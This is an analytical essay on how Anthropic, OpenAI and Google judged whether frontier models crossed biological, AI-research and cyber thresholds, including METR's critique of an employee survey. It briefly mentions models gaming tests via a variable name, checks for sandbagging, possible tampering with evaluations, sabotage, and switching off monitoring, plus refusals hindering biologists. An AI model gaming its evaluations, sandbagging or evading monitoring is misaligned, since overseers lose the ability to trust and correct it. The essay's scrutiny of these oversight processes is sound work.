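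When Anthropic activated the new safeguards, it stated that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if it later concluded the model was below the threshold. It was confident only that Opus 4 fell short of the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. It did not know how well uplift on a written plan predicts uplift in the real world, or how much a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. Anthropic presented the decision as proactive and allowed by its policy, but the policy required it once Anthropic could not make the case for safety.

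The precaution was easier to take because Anthropic had prepared for it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began work on the safeguards while its best model still did not need them. The safeguards against misuse were also narrow. They relied on classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, to block a small class of material about weapons.

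Anthropic also relaxed its security requirements on 14 May, the same month as the release. ASL-3 no longer had to protect against theft by "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with continuing access to the systems that run the model. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats the threshold addresses did not warrant the extra protection. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the requirements that a crossing would trigger while it was deciding whether it could rule one out.

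### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision, though it had no such rule. It classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High for biological risk, the first time it had given a product that classification (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The model did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the human average. It scored below the median expert at correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, and below the experts' consensus on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down. Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with the model gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10, but they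 found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced attacker by months.

OpenAI justified ChatGPT Agent's High rating by arguing that small gains add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the one before will find a small difference every time, and can pass a threshold without declaring it. OpenAI's definition of High avoids this problem in principle by comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, but the tests mostly compared ChatGPT Agent with experts and recent models.

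OpenAI took the precautionary course, although its Safety Advisory Group could have recommended more research instead. The company soon did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release.

### Google's alert threshold

Google sets an alert threshold below the capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, and runs "early warning evaluations" to see whether a model has reached the alert threshold. An alert commits Google to investigating further and planning a response, but it is not a finding that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

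Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google said it needed more evaluation to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. It released Deep Think with extra safeguards, supported by an internal safety case, which is a written argument that the safeguards deal with the risk. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, makes the release decisions.

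Google assessed Deep Think using multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions whose answers experts graded, and attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help from the model. Its answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate. Google withheld the details of its threat scenarios to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model was from the critical level.

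Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the critical level, consulting experts as needed and drawing up a response plan, which usually consists of safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the alert came too early, but no outsider has to agree to the change.

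If a model has reached the critical level, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a public release. This body may consider whether other companies' models are equally capable and less well protected. The framework has rules for models that have reached a critical level and for those that have not, but it does not specify which rules apply while this is undetermined, as it was for Deep Think.

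Google has also reworded the threshold since then. Under the August 2025 wording, a model reached the threshold if it gave an attacker with few resources significant help that substantially increased the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The 2026 version also covers attackers with medium resources and drops the word "substantial". A model now reaches the threshold if its help in certain "reference scenarios" would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition does not describe these scenarios, so it is unclear whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach. Google also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

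In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google had not yet reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). She cited evaluations that Google runs throughout development, and said the company would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards. A year after Deep Think, Google therefore ruled out having reached the threshold, though the threshold was worded differently.

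Google released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. On 30 September, it announced that only a restricted group would have access for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's framework lets it skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, so some outsiders can receive a model before Google has decided whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

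Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October, with separate assessments of the critical level and the new lower tier for these weapons. It also covers outside testing and whether the model recognised tests or underperformed on purpose.

On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, especially for cybersecurity and long tasks. If Google counts Carbon as a new frontier model, the framework requires a full assessment before its first public release. If Google counts it as a later version of Gemini 4, the framework requires one only if Google itself judges that the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

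### Astra's biology results

By the time OpenAI assessed Astra in September 2026, it had a more regular procedure for the High level in biology. It runs four tests of laboratory know-how, because it believes learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices. Each test has an indicative threshold based on how human experts perform.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
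|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above three of the four thresholds and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. But it thinks the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra is above one of the two remaining thresholds.

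The research group Epoch AI found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly. It made an exception for SecureBio's virology test, which Anthropic had considered saturated because models had outscored the experts.

Astra refuses many questions about biology, so its raw scores can understate its ability. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, along with safe answers that leave out part of what was asked, which gives an upper bound. This adjustment changes the outcome on only one of the four tests, tacit knowledge.

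That test has 60 questions, so the 80% threshold is 48 correct answers. Astra's raw score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers, ten below the threshold. Its adjusted score of 90.00% is 54, six above the threshold, because the adjustment gives it credit for 16 questions that it did not fully answer. To reach the threshold without the adjustment, Astra would have to be able to answer at least ten of those 16 correctly.

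Each question has four options, so if Astra guessed on the 16 it refused, it would get about four right and score 70% overall, below the threshold. If it did as well on those 16 as on the 44 it answered, it would get about 14 right and score about 86% overall. The second assumption seems more realistic for a capable model, but the questions it refuses may be harder than the rest.

The choice of threshold matters just as much here. On the other three tests, OpenAI uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but on this one it uses the most common expert answers. When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT Agent, it put the 80th-percentile expert's score on the tacit knowledge test at 63%. Astra's raw score would have reached that threshold without adjustment.

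Counting refusals as successes makes sense for ruling out a threshold. If a model still falls short, as Astra did on published protocols, there is good reason to believe it is below the threshold. A high score counted this way is weaker evidence that a model has crossed it, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. A better approach is to test a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent and for some of Astra's tests at the Critical level.

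SecureBio's outside tests also suggest that Astra's knowledge of biology had not grown as fast as its skill at cyberattack. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on virology troubleshooting, but it scored about the same as its predecessor on questions about human pathogens and slightly worse on a test of advanced biology. It did better than its predecessor on some longer tasks carried out as an agent.

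### Fourteen experts and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI tested Astra for this with four tasks, three of them new, in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. The new tasks use unpublished data, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

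Ordinary expert scores are little use as thresholds here, because the question is whether the model adds to what experts can already do. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tasks through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it also used a statistical baseline for one of them. It says each threshold was difficult to set and that it expects to make changes.

Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on the older task, where it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, against a preliminary threshold of 0.600. On a new task about how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. These gaps are reassuring only if the thresholds are roughly right. A survey of fourteen experts can give a reasonable first estimate, but it cannot establish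 that 0.60 is the score above which a model would help to design a dangerous pathogen.

OpenAI is retiring two earlier tests that show how such measurements can fail. On one, some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer. Astra scored zero on that test and its predecessor scored 7.6%, a difference that is hard to interpret as a measure of biological skill. In the other test, a computer model supplied the "correct" answers, so a high score might only have meant that the AI had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

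### Precaution without confirmation

The case for treating these models as over the threshold is that a biological attack could kill a great many people, while the safeguards mostly block a narrow range of requests. Because the potential losses are so unequal, even a small probability that a model has crossed the threshold is enough to declare that it has, and the mixed results for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent could not rule out a small probability. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence of risk.

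But such a finding can last indefinitely without anyone confirming it. Fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI was still treating its best model as High on a precautionary basis and noting that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out a crossing, although its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. In the meantime, biologists are among those hindered when models refuse legitimate questions. The rating also becomes less informative because it covers both models that might barely have crossed the threshold and models far past it.

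The companies have little incentive to run a trial to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. Confirming the crossing would not change their duties, and refuting it would mainly allow them to remove safeguards they had already built, at some risk to their reputations.

The usual objection to confirming whether a threshold has been crossed is that confirmation is slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial with human subjects only for Anthropic. That trial was a two-day planning exercise. A trial in which novices carry out laboratory tasks needs trained supervisors and many more participants.

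Suppose 5% of novices could complete such a task using only the internet, and a model doubled this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, while Anthropic's groups had 8 to 10. By the time the larger trial ended, the company would probably have released a better model, and critics could reasonably question whether the result still applied.

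Written trials are quicker, and researchers have since completed a broader one. It compared novices who could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology problems, the participants with AI did significantly better on nearly all tasks, with the largest gain on questions about human pathogens. These participants could also check one company's model against another's, as a real attacker might, whereas each company's threshold concerns its own model.

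This makes it more likely that the models of 2025 gave novices real help, which supports the precautionary findings. It does not establish whether those novices could have done the work in a laboratory. OpenAI considers laboratory work one of the main obstacles, and Anthropic said it was unsure about it.

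## Claude Opus 4.6, a survey of sixteen employees, and a rewritten threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a biological weapons threshold. In February 2026 it had similar doubts about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This time it ruled out a crossing, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Later that month it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

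### An entry-level researcher

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic was concerned that progress might become too fast for its existing ways of assessing and reducing risk.

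Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls AI R&D-4 a very high threshold. A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would still fall below it, because the job also requires competence on long projects.

Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to protect the model under its ASL-3 security standard, which it already did, and to write an "affirmative case". This is an argument that identifies the most pressing risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

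A separate internal team criticised the testers' report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the determination.

### Why the tests could not settle it

For each of its automated tests, Anthropic had set a score below which it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. On a set of small research projects modelled on the work of Anthropic's staff, it scored 0.613, just above the cutoff of 0.6, which the test's designer had set by judgment.

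Opus 4.6 was at or near saturation on most of a second set of tasks, in which the model speeds up machine learning code and trains small models. On one task, it made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model used an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry. With the standard scaffold, it achieved less than half the speedup.

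That difference matters because the threshold concerns what a model can do with good elicitation. Anthropic conceded that models with highly effective scaffolding might be close to AI R&D-4.

Opus 4.6 did less well on some other tests. When asked to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a machine, it passed about 66% of the complex tests, short of the 90% line. It also solved an average of only 21 of 45 hard software problems in a test that Anthropic uses for a lower checkpoint. A model that passes tests for a higher level but struggles with one for a lower level probably has uneven skills, which a single score can't show.

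The high scores did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold either. The tasks were short and had clear measures of success, while a junior researcher may spend weeks on a vague assignment. Anthropic had no automated test of that kind of work.

Another weakness of the testing was that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the test software and analyse results. Anthropic considered the risk of tampering insignificant because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but it acknowledged that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

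### Sixteen answers

Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its technical employees, including people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

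Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the model being a replacement, such as that it probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

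The employees' descriptions of the model are better evidence than the vote because they include specific failures at things the job requires. Employees reported that the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long task alone, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and had trouble revising a plan after receiving new information. But some participants had used earlier versions of the model, and they can't all have known what the experimental scaffold could do.

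The vote itself supports much less than the published result suggests. Even if the eleven who answered "unlikely" thought a replacement was impossible, and the other five each put the chance at 50%, the lowest figure that fits their answers, the average would be about 16% (5 × 50% ÷ 16). That is about three times the 5% cutoff that applies if a missed crossing is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. After the follow-up, the average could be anywhere from zero to just under 50%. The case for ruling out a crossing therefore depended heavily on private conversations with five people.

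### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this reasoning with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR rated an objection "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, "significant" if it introduced meaningful uncertainty, and "critical" if it was likely to overturn the conclusion. It found no critical issues.

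| METR's objection | Rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50% | Significant |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue for using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Significant |
| The published result counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
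| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The report left out that the scaffolding improvements were "modest" | Minor |

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Anthropic could easily have done either. This is the most damaging objection to the survey, because a company trying to rule something out needs to know whether its experts consider it remote or merely less likely than not.

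Anthropic named the safety level in the survey's title and told employees in the first line that it would use the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought the wording could nudge employees towards understating the model's abilities, though it did not think it inappropriate to tell them the survey's purpose.

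METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It saw no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though employees might still feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey. Even without pressure, the choice of whom to contact is a problem, because the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. If one of the eleven had misread the question and answered "unlikely", Anthropic would not have found out.

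One of the five never directly told Anthropic that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic explained to METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the response should then be treated as a missing answer. According to METR, the accurate result was that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer the question.

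METR's two remaining significant objections were to the argument built on the survey. First, AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research, so progress might accelerate enormously without any researcher being fully replaced. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to show it.

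### The right conclusion on too little evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it did not think the Risk Report contained enough evidence to establish this, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

METR was persuaded mostly by evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes and some measurements of its abilities, which METR found useful but insufficient.

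In February, Anthropic could not have relied on the months of public use that came later. METR's agreement makes it more likely that the determination was correct, but does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for it at the time. Public use is also weak evidence about AI research, because Opus 4.6 was most likely to automate that research inside an AI company, where outsiders would not necessarily see it.

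### The terms of METR's review

METR began work on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared the unpublished material. It sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two final versions on 27 April. In one version, METR assessed the report as it stood. In the other, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the description of the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it removed those two objections.

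Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review or redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic did neither. METR described the process as a pilot and wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way. Anthropic would therefore have been embarrassed to use its veto, because people would have asked what had happened to the review. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to avoid a veto, but there is no sign that METR did, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the review it published.

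### A higher threshold within weeks

On 10 February Anthropic repeated that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It also published a Sabotage Risk Report on how the model might undermine the company's work and the measures against this. Anthropic had promised such reports when it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, and wrote this one to the standard required of an affirmative case. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March, with access to an unredacted version.

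Anthropic had therefore done most of what a crossing would have required, which is the best defence of its decision. Even if the determination was wrong, it reduced protection only a little. But a precautionary determination would also have required little more of Anthropic. It could have announced, as it had for Opus 4, that it could not rule out a crossing and was acting accordingly. That would have given the public a more accurate picture of how much Anthropic knew.

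Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which had a single threshold for automated research. It has since revised the wording again.

| In force from | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (AI R&D-4) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
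| 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the February wording is how Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5, the higher of its two old thresholds. Anthropic had dropped the lower one, AI R&D-4, which it was finding hard to rule out.

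This made the determination on Opus 4.6 look much safer. In the system card, Anthropic had compared the model with a junior researcher and found the case hard to judge. The summary of the Risk Report compared it with the whole research effort and said it was "far from" full automation. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the summary would not learn how close the model might be to the old threshold.

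The main evidence was still the survey about junior researchers. It works for part of the new threshold, because a model that cannot replace one junior researcher cannot replace them all. It is weak evidence about acceleration, for the reason METR gave, so Anthropic relied on tracking how fast its models improved. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been steady for about a year.

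### What counts as doubling

In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, not just the productivity of researchers, after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy, and doubling the input to research does not generally double the output. But the choice mattered for Opus 4.6, because the median estimate in the February employee survey was that the model raised productivity by 100%, which is a doubling. If doubled productivity had been enough, Anthropic would have had to explain why those estimates did not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

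Under the July wording, the baseline is a pace sustained over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, which is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Anthropic also ruled out counting acceleration that other factors cancel out. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and automated research doubled it again, the overall pace would be unchanged, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on that ground. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, while the threshold exists to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This is coherent, but it means the same model could cross the threshold when chips are plentiful and fall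 below it when they are scarce.

An observed doubling is also late evidence, because Anthropic can measure it only after the pace has changed. The policy partly addresses this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects. METR had recommended tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on various research inputs. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

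### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the February rewrite. The first was that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. The second reason was that Anthropic had found it too rigid to specify exact safeguards for future models in advance.

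Williams and Freund report a third reason, which is that reducing the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed makes it easier to do so honestly. This bears directly on who should decide, because under the old policy, declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have obliged Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

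But it also makes the declaration matter less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to writing an affirmative case at its research threshold. It now recommends that every company make a "strong argument" for safety at that point, and its own Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that the promise was always conditional, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

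Overall, they came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. Their remaining worry is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

A harsher reading is that Anthropic raised the threshold because a model was about to cross it. The timing fits, but Anthropic's plans predated Opus 4.6, since at least one senior member of staff had been pushing for the change for about a year. Both explanations could be true, because Anthropic could have had good reasons to rewrite the rule and still have benefited from doing so just before the old one became inconvenient.

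The first Risk Report offers some support for the argument about incentives. Version 3.0 introduced a threshold for models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and could plausibly sabotage them. Anthropic found that some of its models had crossed it, but argued that they would not do so. Its own commitment at this threshold was mainly to describe the risk and its monitoring in Risk Reports, and it declared the crossing without the difficulty it had with AI R&D-4. But this is only one example, and a company can easily see how much access it has given a model.

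### From helping experts to replacing them

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Since May 2026, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model would have to let this team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The damage now has to be comparable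 to that of COVID-19 or worse.

The rewritten threshold requires more of the model, since replacing a world-class specialist is harder than significantly helping a team, but the weapon can be less destructive. Anthropic explained only that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. The overall effect is unclear, because a model might meet the old threshold but not the new one, or the reverse.

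Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 show why it matters whether a threshold refers to helping people or replacing a specialist. In one trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours over three days designing new biological procedures. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, which someone could reasonably call significant help. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the model had clearly not replaced a leading specialist.

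In a second trial, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had previously treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which a model is less likely to reach. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so the model met neither threshold.

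Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold Anthropic then had, which concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. It admitted the case was less clear than it would like, partly because it had limited information about who the attackers might be and what they would need. The model was also Anthropic's first to exceed the rule-out lines on all six tasks in a computational biology set. The Risk Report, using the version 3.0 wording, described the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

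### Who decides under the July policy

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final determination and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which previously went to all staff with regular clearance.

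The board and the Trust must both approve a report if its case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because in a reckless industry a company could use that argument to justify almost any release. However, neither body has to approve an ordinary finding that a model is below a threshold.

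The same two executives also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. These changes need approval from the board, which must first consult the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides questions of interpretation, such as what a disputed phrase in a threshold means.

### When outsiders must review the finding

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the research threshold, and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not properly assess its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that extensive.

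The first condition defeats much of the purpose of a review. Outsiders most need to catch a mistaken finding that a model is below the threshold, but such a finding does not trigger a review. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 finding exposed the miscounted answer and the 50% option, yet this rule would not have required it. The rule also would not require a review if Anthropic declared a crossing and published a report with few redactions, though outsiders could then examine the reasoning themselves.

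Version 3.2 reduced this problem in April. Anthropic now has to arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the Trust asks for one, whatever the finding, and the Trust has to approve the reviewers. But the Trust can only make good use of its power to request a review if it suspects a mistake, and most of what it knows about the models comes from Anthropic's briefings.

The policy gives formal reviewers better terms than METR had. They and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations should not depend entirely on companies like it for revenue. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days.

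Even so, the executives approve the report before it goes to the board, and the formal review begins within a week of that. Reviewers can criticise the determination but cannot delay it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

### Mythos Preview and the August report

METR's review applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR finished it, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

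In May Anthropic assessed its next release, Opus 4.8, by comparing it with Mythos Preview. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities, and that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained low with the existing safeguards. Comparing a new model with the most capable earlier one saves work, but if Anthropic underestimated Mythos Preview, it would repeat the error for every model it judged to be no more capable.

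Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The report again assessed automated research, other risks from autonomous AI, and biological and chemical weapons. It considered both the total risk and the risk Anthropic's models add to everyone else's. The July policy lets Anthropic set the coverage date up to 30 days before publication, which gives staff time to be thorough but leaves out the newest work. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of that determination.

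In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that a month had become a long time in AI development. He noted that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review of the report, and argued that it should at least request one for the next report.

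## GPT-5.3-Codex and the state laws that bind companies to their frameworks

Until 2026, a company that departed from its own safety framework mainly risked its reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires the largest AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI was treating its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack but had not put in place a safeguard its framework lists at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguard also depended on a finding that the model could act alone for long periods, and it had no reliable test for that.

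### How the model came to be rated High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Before rating a model High for cyberattack, the company looked for strong results on three tests, which cover hacking competitions, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

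GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, only on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. It did no better on the competitions, and on the web applications it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87%. OpenAI uses the web test to measure consistency, which it had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

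OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because nobody defends the simulated networks used in testing. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High but treated it as High because it could not rule that out, as it had done with ChatGPT Agent in biology.

### "In conjunction with"

For models at the High level for cyberattack, OpenAI's framework requires security controls and safeguards against misuse by outsiders. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, which cover cases where the model itself is the attacker. A model that is good at hacking and that staff use throughout the company might switch off its own monitoring or sabotage research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog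 group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". But it argued that its framework did not require such safeguards for this model. In a note in the card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

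The framework does use the words "in conjunction with", but they appear in the column that describes the risk, and the safeguards are in the next column.

| Part of the framework | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Risks of a High model | In conjunction with long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to track all other risks |
| Safeguards for a High model | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy |
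| Responses to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category |
| Arguments that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | Five, one of which is that the model cannot act autonomously |

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards as soon as a model is High for cyberattack, because the column that lists them sets no other condition. The last row supports this reading, because it lists a lack of autonomy among the ways to show that the safeguards are sufficient. That would be odd if a lack of autonomy meant that OpenAI needed no misalignment safeguards at all.

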